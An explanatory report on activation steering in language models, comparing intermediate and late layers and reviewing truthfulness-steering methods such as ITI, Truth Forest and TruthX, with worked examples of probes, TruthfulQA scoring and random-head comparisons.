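# Which layer to steer in a language model: intermediate versus late layers

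## What a layer is, what steering changes, and how a layer is chosen

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing its weights. It alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to each word, most often by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to give them a persona, and to make them refuse more or fewer requests. It takes little compute compared with retraining, and the person steering can turn the effect up, down or off.

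A language model computes its activations in a stack of layers, 32 in many small models and 80 in some larger ones, so anyone steering a model has to choose where in the stack to do it. The usual advice is to steer near the middle. To judge that advice, readers need to know what a layer does and how researchers measure whether steering has worked.

### Inside a layer

A language model first splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta that many steering studies use, the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer then reads these vectors and adds to them. A token's vector, as it changes from layer to layer, is called its residual stream.

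A layer has two parts, or modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and it consists of parallel units called attention heads. The feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token separately; researchers often think of it as the place where a model keeps facts learned in training. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, a study of steering for truthfulness, describe the residual stream as the main line through the model, with attention extracting information from the context, the FFN extracting it from the weights, and both adding what they find to the line. As a sum, for layer l:

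h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + FFN output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Adding a vector at one layer

Steering at layer l replaces the stream's vector h at that point with

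h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a single number. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, who compare several ways of computing v, note that the addition often takes place at every generated token, and that the model computes all later components and tokens from the steered vector.

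By the time the vector is added, layers 1 to l have already processed that token, so only the layers above l compute anything from h′. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, accordingly write the steered model as the layers from L+1 to the end, applied to the activations at layer L plus v. Steering does affect the lower layers indirectly, because a word chosen under steering becomes part of the text they process next.

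A vector added at layer 13 of 32 therefore has 19 layers still to pass through. A vector added after layer 32 has none, and its effect is simple enough to write down. Leaving aside a rescaling step that comes just before the matrix,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The second term does not depend on the text, so it raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others by fixed amounts. A vector added at an earlier layer can have that effect too, since the residual stream carries it forward, but the layers in between can also turn it into different changes in different contexts. This could help if later modules convert a general push towards truthfulness into the right answer to the question at hand, or hurt if the altered vector is unlike anything those modules processed in training. A given α is also a weaker push in later layers, because activations grow in size with depth.

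Researchers also choose where within the layer to steer. Im and Li tried four places: the attention module's output, the stream just after that output joins it, the FFN's output, and the stream just after the FFN's output joins it. The last tended to work best in their tests. Adding a fixed vector to a module's output just before it joins the stream gives the same sum as adding the vector to the stream just after, so much of the difference between the four places probably comes from which activations Im and Li used to compute v.

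### Computing the vector

Most methods start from contrastive pairs, texts that differ in the behaviour of interest: one question with a true answer and with a false one, for example. The researcher runs both texts through the model, records the activations at layer l, and subtracts. With N pairs, the mean-difference vector is

v = (1/N) × the sum over all pairs of (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ comes from the text that shows the wanted behaviour and h⁻ from the other one. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that three pairs gave these values:

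| Pair | True answer, h⁺ | False answer, h⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 6) | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |

The differences average to v = (2, 1). If the model's state is (1, 3) while it answers a new question, steering with α = 1 moves the state to (3, 4), α = 2 moves it to (5, 5), and α = −1 moves it to (−1, 2).

Im and Li prove that no other single vector v brings the shifted false-answer activations closer, in mean squared distance, to their true-answer partners than this average does. The theorem concerns distances within one layer, so it doesn't establish which layer to use or whether a model whose activations have moved the right way will also write better text. Their experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat covered seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. The mean-difference vector beat the three alternatives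 for all seven on multiple-choice questions, but for only four in free-form answers. On test questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, steering with this vector lowered the probability of that answer by between 7 and 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. A possible reason is that steering moves every state equally far, including those already on the true side, such as (3, 1) in the toy example.

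A researcher can also train the vector by gradient descent on the model's outputs, or take it from a probe.

### Three ways to choose the layer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and compares it with a threshold. In the toy example, the rule "true if twice the first number plus the second exceeds 6.5" sorts all six points correctly. Its weights, (2, 1), happen to match v here, but on real data the two can differ in both direction and length. A researcher can train one probe per layer, test each on unseen examples, and steer at the layer with the highest accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use this method to choose among the 64 modules of a 32-layer model. It is quick because ranking the layers requires no steering. However, high accuracy at layer l shows only that the property is present in the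 activations there in a simple form. Later layers may not use it, so the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the best one to steer.

A layer sweep tests control directly by steering at each candidate layer in turn, scoring the outputs, and keeping the layer that scores best. Im and Li ran a sweep with mean-difference vectors and found that performance rose towards the middle of the model, peaked around layer 13, and then fell. They used layer 13 for every method in their comparison. This kept the layer constant, but layer 13 was the best layer for mean-difference vectors, and the other methods might have done better at a different layer.

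Sweeps also require many runs. Im and Li tried six steering strengths for each method at layer 13; trying six at each of 32 layers would take 192 runs for every behaviour. Testing fewer strengths could make a layer look poor only because it needed a larger or smaller α. The best-scoring layer then needs testing on held-out data, since the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

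The third option is to compute a score for each layer from its activations, without training a classifier or steering the model. A simple score would divide the distance between the average true and average false activations by the scatter within each group. Such scores take about as little compute as probes. As with probes, a layer that separates the two groups well may not be one where pushing the activations changes the output.

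### Relative depth, and what "layer 13" means

Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models of different sizes, but relative depth is. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. In this report, "intermediate" means roughly the middle third of a model's layers, and "late" means roughly the last third.

| Layer | Relative depth | Layers still to come |
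|---|---|---|
| 13 of 32 | 41% | 19 |
| 15 of 32 | 47% | 17 |
| 33 of 80 | 41% | 47 |
| 50 of 80 | 62.5% | 30 |

All four layers are intermediate, including layer 50, because the last third begins at layer 22 in a 32-layer model and at layer 54 in an 80-layer model. Layer 13 of 32 and layer 33 of 80 are at about the same relative depth, but the larger model has more than twice as many layers left to process the change. Treating these layers as equivalent assumes that a larger model spreads the same stages of work over more layers, which may be only partly true.

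Papers also number layers differently. Some count from 1, as Zhang and colleagues do, and others count from 0, as most program code does, which makes "layer 13" the fourteenth layer. Some methods edit the input to a layer and others edit its output. "Steering at layer 13" can therefore mean changing the stream after 12, 13 or 14 layers, a range of about 6 percentage points of relative depth in a 32-layer model. Two papers that report best layers one or two apart may well have found the same best layer, but these differences are too small to turn a middle layer into a late one.

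### TruthfulQA

Much of the early case for steering intermediate layers rests on one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues designed it to detect falsehoods that a model learns by imitating human text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis; a correct reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. They tested their first batch of questions on GPT-3 and kept the 437 that it did not consistently get right, then wrote 380 more without that filter.

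Steering studies report several scores from these questions. The multiple-choice scores are computed from the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, given the question, so the model does not write anything. MC1 is the share of questions on which the designated correct answer is more probable than every false one. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability of all the reference answers. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 (the designated one) and 0.01, and three false answers 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The question fails MC1 because 0.03 is greater than 0.02. Its MC2 score is 0.03 out of 0.08, or 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe MC2 differently, as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together are more probable than the false ones, which would give this question a score of zero.

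True\*Info grades written answers using two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one to judge whether an answer is true and one to judge whether it is informative. The second judge is needed because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore score 100% on True and 0% on Info. The commonly used prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and steering can make a model more likely to give this reply. Zhang and colleagues found that Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that steers attention heads, produced it on 187 of the 817 questions, while their own method produced it on 87.

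Zhang and colleagues compute True\*Info by multiplying the two percentages, which only partly corrects for this. A model that answered half the questions with "I have no comment" and the other half with informative falsehoods would score 50% on True and 50% on Info, hence 25% on True\*Info, even though none of its answers was both true and informative. Under a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3's answers were 58.1% true and 63.3% informative, a product of about 37%, but only 21.4% were both. Lin and colleagues' combined score avoids this problem by multiplying the two scores for each answer before averaging. A gain in True\*Info is therefore easier to interpret when the paper also reports True and Info separately.

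The judges have weaknesses too. The truth judge matched human labels 90–96% of the time in validation, but Lin and colleagues found that it tends to misclassify longer, qualified or indirect answers, and they warn of a strong bias towards calling long answers informative. Steering could therefore shift the score just by changing how long or how hedged the answers are. The labels are also disputed. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of this was the checkers' error. A later comment on *Gaming TruthfulQA* called many of the questions badly labelled; one of the benchmark's authors conceded that there are mistakes but replied that the commenter had pointed to only one question. Sampling error matters at least as much for comparing layers. On 817 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points,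 so a layer's lead of a point or two over its neighbour is weak evidence that it is better.

A more serious criticism came in 2025, when Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, introduced a version with one true and one false answer. They point out that some false options paraphrase one another, so a model that sees all the options together can look for the odd one out. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the full list, which they take as evidence that models were not exploiting the extra options much and that past results probably hold. The original MC1 is less exposed to this trick because it scores each answer separately.

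It is still affected by differences in style between true and false answers. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, found that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A classifier using only six surface features, such as negation, hedging and length, identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without the question. A steering vector that only made the model more likely to start with "No" could therefore raise its multiple-choice scores, and a last-layer vector could do this through the fixed bonus it gives certain words. On the audit's cleaned set of 476 pairs, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%, close to chance. Fourteen open-weight models rank in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915). This gives some reassurance about comparisons between models, but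 the layers of a single steered model could still rank differently on the two sets.

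## Inference-Time Intervention: attention heads chosen by a probe, then tested against random heads

Much of the later work on steering for truthfulness builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers individual attention heads instead of whole layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, on TruthfulQA. A probe on the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model wrote true answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a probe would score 50% by guessing. Still, Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the activations held information about truth that wasn't reaching the output, and they designed ITI to bring it there.

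### Choosing 48 heads out of 1,024

LLaMA-7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. For every token, each head produces 128 numbers, which the layer multiplies by a matrix and adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head. They turned the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each with a true or false label, ran every pair through the model, and recorded each head's output at the last token of the answer. The probe for a head is a logistic regression:

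p(true) = sigmoid(θ · o)

Here o is the head's output, θ is a list of 128 learned weights, and the sigmoid function converts the weighted sum into a probability. Li and colleagues fitted each probe on four fifths of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest.

Many heads in every layer did no better than chance. The best one, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy, at a relative depth of 44%. Li and colleagues describe the information as mostly processed in early to middle layers, with a few heads standing out in each layer. A probe that read all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4%, so the best head had almost as much linearly readable information as the whole set.

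The depth of the selected heads varies between models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, found that the same selection rule picks heads mainly from layers 10 to 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that the best heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat are spread fairly evenly across all layers. The ranking of heads within a layer may not mean much. *HalluTracer* (2026), which uses probes to detect hallucinations, reports that a randomly drawn head predicts truthfulness nearly as well as the best head in the same layer.

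It is also unclear how far these probes detect truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier truthfulness probes failed on simple changes such as negation, which suggests that they had learned features that only correlate with truth in their training data. TruthfulQA has at least one such feature, since its true answers begin with a negation more often than its false ones.

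### The direction, its scale and the edit

ITI keeps the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, just under 5% of the total, and pushes each one in a "truthful" direction. Li and colleagues compared several directions at these heads in LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each. One was the probe's weight vector θ, because moving o along θ raises the probe's estimate fastest. It raised True\*Info from 30.5% to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the mean-difference vector and 31.2% for a random direction. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may well not be the one that causes truthful text.

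The edit to each chosen head is

o′ = o + ασu

where u is the mean-difference direction rescaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along u. The σ puts heads on a common scale. If one head's activations vary along u with a standard deviation of 0.2 and another's with a standard deviation of 2, then α = 15 moves the first by 3 and the second by 30. A steering strength defined this way should be less sensitive to the growth of activations with depth than a plain α.

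ITI repeats the addition at every token the model generates. Because the added term never changes, the edits within a layer sum to one constant vector in the residual stream, which a developer can build into the layer's bias terms. ITI therefore amounts to steering many layers at once, with each layer's vector restricted to what its chosen heads can add to the residual stream.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15 after a sweep on 81 questions. True\*Info first rose and then fell as the strength increased, because strongly steered models answered "I have no comment" more often. Setting α to 15 shifts a head by 15 standard deviations, which is far outside its normal range, but moving the chosen heads by even 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's behaviour.

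### What ITI achieved

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. All figures below are percentages, and Info is True\*Info divided by True.

| Model | True\*Info | True | Info | Multiple choice (MC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 97 → 94 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
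| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca had the most impressive result, as its truthfulness doubled and its answers stayed informative. Vicuna's answers became more truthful but less informative. In all three models, multiple-choice scores changed much less than scores for written answers. With the same vectors and settings, LLaMA-7B also improved on three other question sets, by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and about 4.5 on MMLU. Prompting did better than ITI when each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave LLaMA-7B a True\*Info of 49.5%, against 43.5% for ITI and 51.4% for the two together.

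Li and colleagues tested location once, by comparing the 48 chosen heads with all 1,024. Editing the 48 gave 42.3%, while editing all 1,024, at the best strength for that arrangement, gave 35.4%. Editing fewer heads therefore helped, but the test doesn't show that these 48 were better than another 48. Li and colleagues also didn't compare layers by steering at each one, so ITI's support for early and middle layers comes from the accuracy of the probes, the same criterion that TruthX later used to choose its modules.

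ITI has also been less dependable on newer models. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered MC1 from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the keys and values they use to read earlier tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the same design and Liao and colleagues measured a gain on it, from 39.1% to 41.1%.

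The linear probe may be part of the problem. Zhan and colleagues ranked heads with a nonlinear model of their activations, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their top 48 heads hardly overlapped with ITI's. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering ten heads with mean-difference vectors at a fixed strength raised MC1 from 28.5% without steering to 37.6% with their ranking and 31.4% with ITI's. Steering all 1,024 heads lowered it to 17.8%.

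### Truth Forest

Li and colleagues read activations at the end of a complete answer, but ITI acts while the model is still writing one. Chen, Sun and colleagues tried to remove this mismatch in *Truth Forest* (2024, first released in 2023) with a procedure called Random Peek, which cuts each answer off at a random point and records the heads' outputs there. They also trained several probes per head, with a penalty that pushes the probes' directions towards right angles so that each picks up a different feature. The steering direction is a weighted sum of these directions, with each probe weighted about a third as much as the one before it. As in ITI, the method edits the 48 heads with the best probes.

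On LLaMA-7B this raised True\*Info from 29.6% to 50.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from Random Peek, which reached 49.7% without the extra probes, while the extra probes reached 36.7% without Random Peek. The best variant replaced the probe directions with mean-difference vectors computed from the truncated answers. It scored 63.2%, against 42.1% for ITI in the same comparison. Of its answers, 77.2% were true, and the True\*Info score implies that about 82% were informative.

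Random Peek also changed which heads the probes selected. Only 19 of its top 48 heads were among the top 48 from the last token. That is more than the two or so that two random draws of 48 heads would share, but most of the selected heads still changed when the probes read a different part of the answer. This makes it less plausible that either list shows where the model represents truth.

### The random-heads test

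Many interpretability researchers nonetheless argue this way. They use a probe to select heads, find that editing those heads makes the model more truthful, and conclude that the heads encode truthfulness. In work on factual knowledge, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already objected in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best available. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the argument directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using ITI as the example.

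They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, like LLaMA-7B, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They describe ITI as editing 16 heads, although Li and colleagues used 48 for their main results. They then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed ITI's vectors for every set, and steered at a range of strengths.

With these vectors, steering at the probe-chosen heads gave higher True\*Info scores than steering at the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

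Wang and Veitch noticed, however, that ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head with a weak probe also gets a bad vector. As a rough calculation, suppose that a head's 128 numbers each scatter with standard deviation s, and that a researcher averages 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers. Sampling noise then adds a random component of length about 0.5s to the mean-difference vector. If the true means lie 2s apart, a probe can reach about 84% accuracy, close to that of the best head in LLaMA-7B, and the vector points in almost exactly the right direction. If they lie 0.1s apart, a probe reaches about 52% and the vector is mostly noise. ITI rescales both vectors to length 1 before applying σ, so it pushes the second head just as hard in a nearly random direction, which Li and colleagues had found to have almost no effect.

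The random heads might therefore have failed because they don't affect truthfulness, or because averaging didn't produce the right vector for them. To tell these explanations apart, Wang and Veitch needed the best possible edit at each set of heads.

### How preference training finds a better edit

They obtained it by borrowing a method that developers use to align whole models. Preference training takes pairs of answers to one question, a preferred one and a rejected one, and adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer. TruthfulQA supplies such pairs directly, and Wang and Veitch built 6,560 of them for training. Their version, called IPO, minimises this loss over the pairs:

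loss = ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ) )²

Here y⁺ is the true answer and y⁻ the false one, π is a probability under the edited model, and π₀ is the same probability under the original. The two logarithms together measure how far the edit has shifted the log odds towards the true answer, and the loss is zero when that shift equals 1/(2τ). Suppose the original model gives the true answer a probability of 0.02 and the false one 0.03, which are odds of 2 to 3. With τ = 0.5 the target shift is 1, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, to roughly 1.8 to 1. With τ = 0.1 the target shift is 5, which multiplies them by about 148. The loss penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so training stops raising the odds once they reach the target, and this should limit damage to the model's other behaviour.

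Ordinary preference training changes weights throughout the model. Wang and Veitch allowed only a change that works like steering. In each layer they edit, the residual stream receives the extra term

(a · o) W b

where o now stands for the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, laid end to end, and W is the matrix that carries those outputs into the stream. The vector b does the job of ITI's direction. The number a · o does the job of the steering strength, but the model recomputes it at every token, so the push can be strong in one context and weak or even reversed in another. Setting b to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads confines the edit to them. Gradient descent then finds the a and b that do most to favour true answers over false ones.

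To get an upper bound for comparison, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit without restricting which heads it could change. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, though it changes only the attention output matrices, and those only slightly. It gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, far better than ITI's.

Training an edit at only the 16 probe-chosen heads did about as well as this ceiling. But when Wang and Veitch trained edits at the random sets of heads from the earlier test, these often did just as well, so the probe-chosen heads no longer had a clear advantage.

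Sixteen heads might give training so much freedom that their location stops mattering, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each one. Five of the 24 matched the ceiling, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well alone, which makes it hard to say that truthfulness is located in any one of them. With so few draws, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

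### Finding a good place for a simple vector

A head can be useful for steering even if it stores nothing about truth. Its 128 numbers can move the residual stream in only a small fraction of the possible directions, but if one of those directions leads later layers to produce truthful text, training a steering vector can find it. Averaging activations can find it only if the head's activations already differ between true and false answers. The probe tests for that difference, so it can find heads where an averaged vector works, even if those heads are not where the model stores truthfulness.

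Probe accuracy thus remains a sensible guide for steering with mean-difference vectors, although the results of Zhan and colleagues suggest that a better one exists. Its value for trained vectors is much less certain.

Wang and Veitch need only one counterexample. If editing random heads can work as well as editing the supposedly special ones, a successful edit can't by itself show that a location is special. Wang and Veitch don't show that location never matters, and 19 of their 24 single heads fell short of the ceiling.

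The trained edit can also use information from outside the chosen heads, which makes "random head" a slightly misleading name. In the procedure as Wang and Veitch describe it, only b is confined to those heads. The vector a, which sets the strength of the edit, can still draw on all 32 heads in the layer, including any with accurate probes. Training a constant vector at the same heads would have ruled this out. Wang and Veitch mention that option but preferred the more flexible edit because they wanted the best possible result at each location.

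With trained edits, probe-chosen heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, but a smaller one than with ITI's vectors. An edit can raise these scores by making a true reference answer more likely than a false one, even if both remain so improbable that the model would never write either. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probe-chosen heads may matter for what a model "knows", in the sense of ranking true answers above false ones, without being special for controlling what it writes. They caution that their data don't establish this.

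### Random heads in other models

Wang and Veitch tested Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, on one benchmark. Two other studies ran similar but not identical comparisons. Liao and colleagues applied averaged vectors to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) used preference training to find a constant vector for each head, so its edits couldn't vary in strength with the context.

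| Study | Model | Vector | Score (%) | Unedited | Random heads | Probe-chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Averaged | True\*Info | 62.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2-7B | Trained | MC1 | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Trained | MC1 | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2-13B | Trained | MC1 | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 |

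The probe-chosen heads do better than random heads in every row, and Yin and colleagues conclude that choosing the right heads matters. But with trained vectors, random heads gave more than 90% of the improvement in two of the three models. Llama 2-7B is the exception, with a gap of more than ten points. All three comparisons use multiple-choice scores, on which Wang and Veitch also found that probe-chosen heads did somewhat better, so the comparisons don't contradict the result for written answers.

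The advantage also depends on the task. When Yin and colleagues trained vectors for a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads beat probe-chosen heads by one to three points in all three models. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found no consistent improvement from steering models towards correct reasoning, either at heads whose activations separated correct from incorrect steps or at random heads.

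### Heads and layers

Wang and Veitch's test doesn't settle whether intermediate or late layers are better to steer, because it compares heads by probe accuracy and doesn't sort them by depth. A random draw of 24 heads puts about eight in each third of the model, so all five of the successful heads could have come from the middle third. A random set of 16 heads usually includes about five from the middle third, and those five could account for most of the effect. The results are equally compatible with middle layers being the best place to steer and with depth hardly mattering once training finds the vector.

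Besides ranking single heads, Yin and colleagues trained a probe on all the heads of each layer together, then trained an edit on the heads in the layer with the most accurate probe. In two of the three models, this worked worse than editing the same number of random heads. MC1 was 31.5% against 54.3% for random heads in Llama 2-13B, and 46.7% against 55.2% in Gemma-7B. In Llama 2-7B the probe-chosen layer did better, with 52.6% against 46.6%. The random heads came from many layers while the chosen ones came almost entirely from one, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of spreading an edit across layers.

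## TruthX: editing the modules where truthfulness is easiest to read

Like ITI, TruthX uses probes to choose where to edit, but Zhang and colleagues also compared depths. They edited one attention or FFN module at a time and recorded the model's multiple-choice score. Editing modules in the middle layers gave the best scores, and researchers often take this as a reason to steer there.

### Separating truth from meaning

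A true answer and a false one differ in meaning as well as in truth, so the average difference between their activations mixes the two. TruthX tries to separate them, first by comparing only the tokens that both answers contain. For a TruthfulQA question about what people can learn in their sleep, a true answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep" and a false one is "People can learn languages in their sleep". The shared tokens include "learn", "their" and "sleep". For each shared token, TruthX takes the output of one module from the true answer and from the false one. Each output is a list x of 4,096 numbers in most 7B models.

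An auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, processes these lists. It has two encoders, each of which compresses x to 1,024 numbers. One produces a "truthful" part t and the other a "semantic" part s, and a decoder rebuilds x from both:

x ≈ Dec(s + Attn(s, t))

Attn is a small attention operation that mixes t into s. Training pursues three goals at once. The first is to rebuild x accurately.

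The second is to make t carry the truth and s the meaning, using a contrastive loss. For a given sample, the loss is

−log( sum of e^(sim/0.1) over samples of the same class / sum of e^(sim/0.1) over all samples compared )

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose that the t of a true sample has a similarity of 0.8 to another true sample and 0.2 to a false one. The loss is then about 0.002. If the two similarities were equal it would be 0.69, and if they were swapped it would be 6. Training therefore pulls true samples together in the truthful space and pushes false ones away. In the semantic space the classes are tokens instead: "sleep" in the true answer should lie close to "sleep" in the false answer and far from "learn".

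The third goal is to make t editable. The auto-encoder swaps the truthful parts of a matched pair of true and false activations, and the decoder has to turn each activation into the other.

After training, the truthful direction δ is the average t of all true samples minus the average t of all false ones. This is a mean-difference vector, but in the compressed space. To edit a module while the model is answering, TruthX decodes its activation twice, with t shifted forwards and backwards, and takes the difference:

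Δ = Dec(s + Attn(s, t + δ)) − Dec(s + Attn(s, t − δ))

x′ = x + αΔ

The two shifted versions lie 2δ apart, so if decoding were linear, α = 1 would move the activation by twice the distance between the true and false centres. But decoding isn't linear, so Δ depends on the token as well as on δ. Unlike ITI, TruthX therefore doesn't add the same vector at every token.

All these parts contribute to the result. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full method reached an MC1 of 54.2%. MC1 fell to 41.6% when Zhang and colleagues trained on all tokens instead of the shared ones, to 43.7% without the semantic space, and to 45.4% without the swapping goal. Without the contrastive loss, MC1 was 34.6%, the same as for the unedited model.

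### Choosing ten modules out of 64

TruthX also uses its auto-encoder as a probe. The auto-encoder compresses a module's activation and labels it true if the result is more similar to the centre of the true samples than to the centre of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate these labels were for each module on validation questions, then edited the ten most accurate modules, just under a sixth of the total.

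The rule selects modules regardless of depth, so one in layer 2 or layer 30 could qualify if its probe were accurate enough, and the ten need not be adjacent. Zhang and colleagues call them the "top k layers", but k counts modules, so k = 10 can cover anywhere from five layers, with both modules edited in each, to ten. Someone who steers all of a model's middle layers, or picks layer 15 because TruthX works in the middle, isn't following TruthX's procedure.

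Zhang and colleagues used half of TruthfulQA for training and validation and tested on the other half. They split the first half's 408 questions three to one between training and validation, which leaves about 100 for ranking the modules. That is probably enough to tell a good region from a bad one, but not enough to rank modules whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

### Results on TruthfulQA

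On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthX raised MC1 from 34.64% to 54.22% and True\*Info from 31.90% to 65.45%. True rose from 37.0% to 73.0% and Info from 86.3% to 89.7%, so the model didn't become more truthful by declining to answer. In the same comparison, ITI scored 32.4% on True\*Info and Truth Forest scored 54.6%.

Zhang and colleagues applied TruthX to 13 models and report an average gain of about 20 points in True\*Info and 15 in MC1. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they used for most of their analyses, had the largest True\*Info gain, while ChatGLM3-6B gained only 2.3 points and Baichuan2-7B-Chat only 4.2.

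The effect of the edit depends on the direction δ. Reversing it lowered MC1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 15.5%, while random directions in the truthful space left it at about 35%. The direction is also specific to a model family. An auto-encoder trained on Llama-2-7B, the base model for Llama-2-7B-Chat, raised the chat model's MC1 to 45.7%. One trained on Mistral-7B lowered it to 18.2%, even though the two models' activations are the same size.

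### The evidence for layers 10 to 20

For each of 12 models, Zhang and colleagues plotted probe accuracy by module and the MC1 score when TruthX edits only that module. They report that both are higher in layers 10–20 of 32. The plots number layers from 0, so these are the 11th to the 21st layers, at relative depths of 34% to 66%. Probe accuracy reached about 90% at some layers and was similar for attention and FFN modules. Even the worst modules presumably beat guessing, since the accuracy scale starts at 70% in the attention plot and 55% in the FFN plot.

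The MC1 curves come from a layer sweep and are better evidence than ITI offered, because they measure the effect of editing at each depth. They also cover 12 models from several developers. But they don't rule out that late layers would work as well with a better edit. TruthX uses the same auto-encoder design to read truthfulness and to compute Δ, so a module with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor edit. Wang and Veitch showed the same problem in ITI. For example, when TruthX was trained without the contrastive loss, its edit had no learned separation to use and had no effect on MC1.

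The sweep also used only MC1, and a module that improves multiple-choice scores may not improve written answers. Across the 13 models, the two kinds of gain have almost nothing to do with each other:

| Model | Gain in MC1 (points) | Gain in True\*Info (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 10.4 | 31.0 |
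| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 4.2 | 24.6 |

The correlation across all 13 models, computed from the published scores, is about −0.03. Thirteen models are too few to estimate it precisely, and differences between models may not carry over to layers within one model. Still, it would be risky to assume that the layer with the best MC1 also gives the best written answers.

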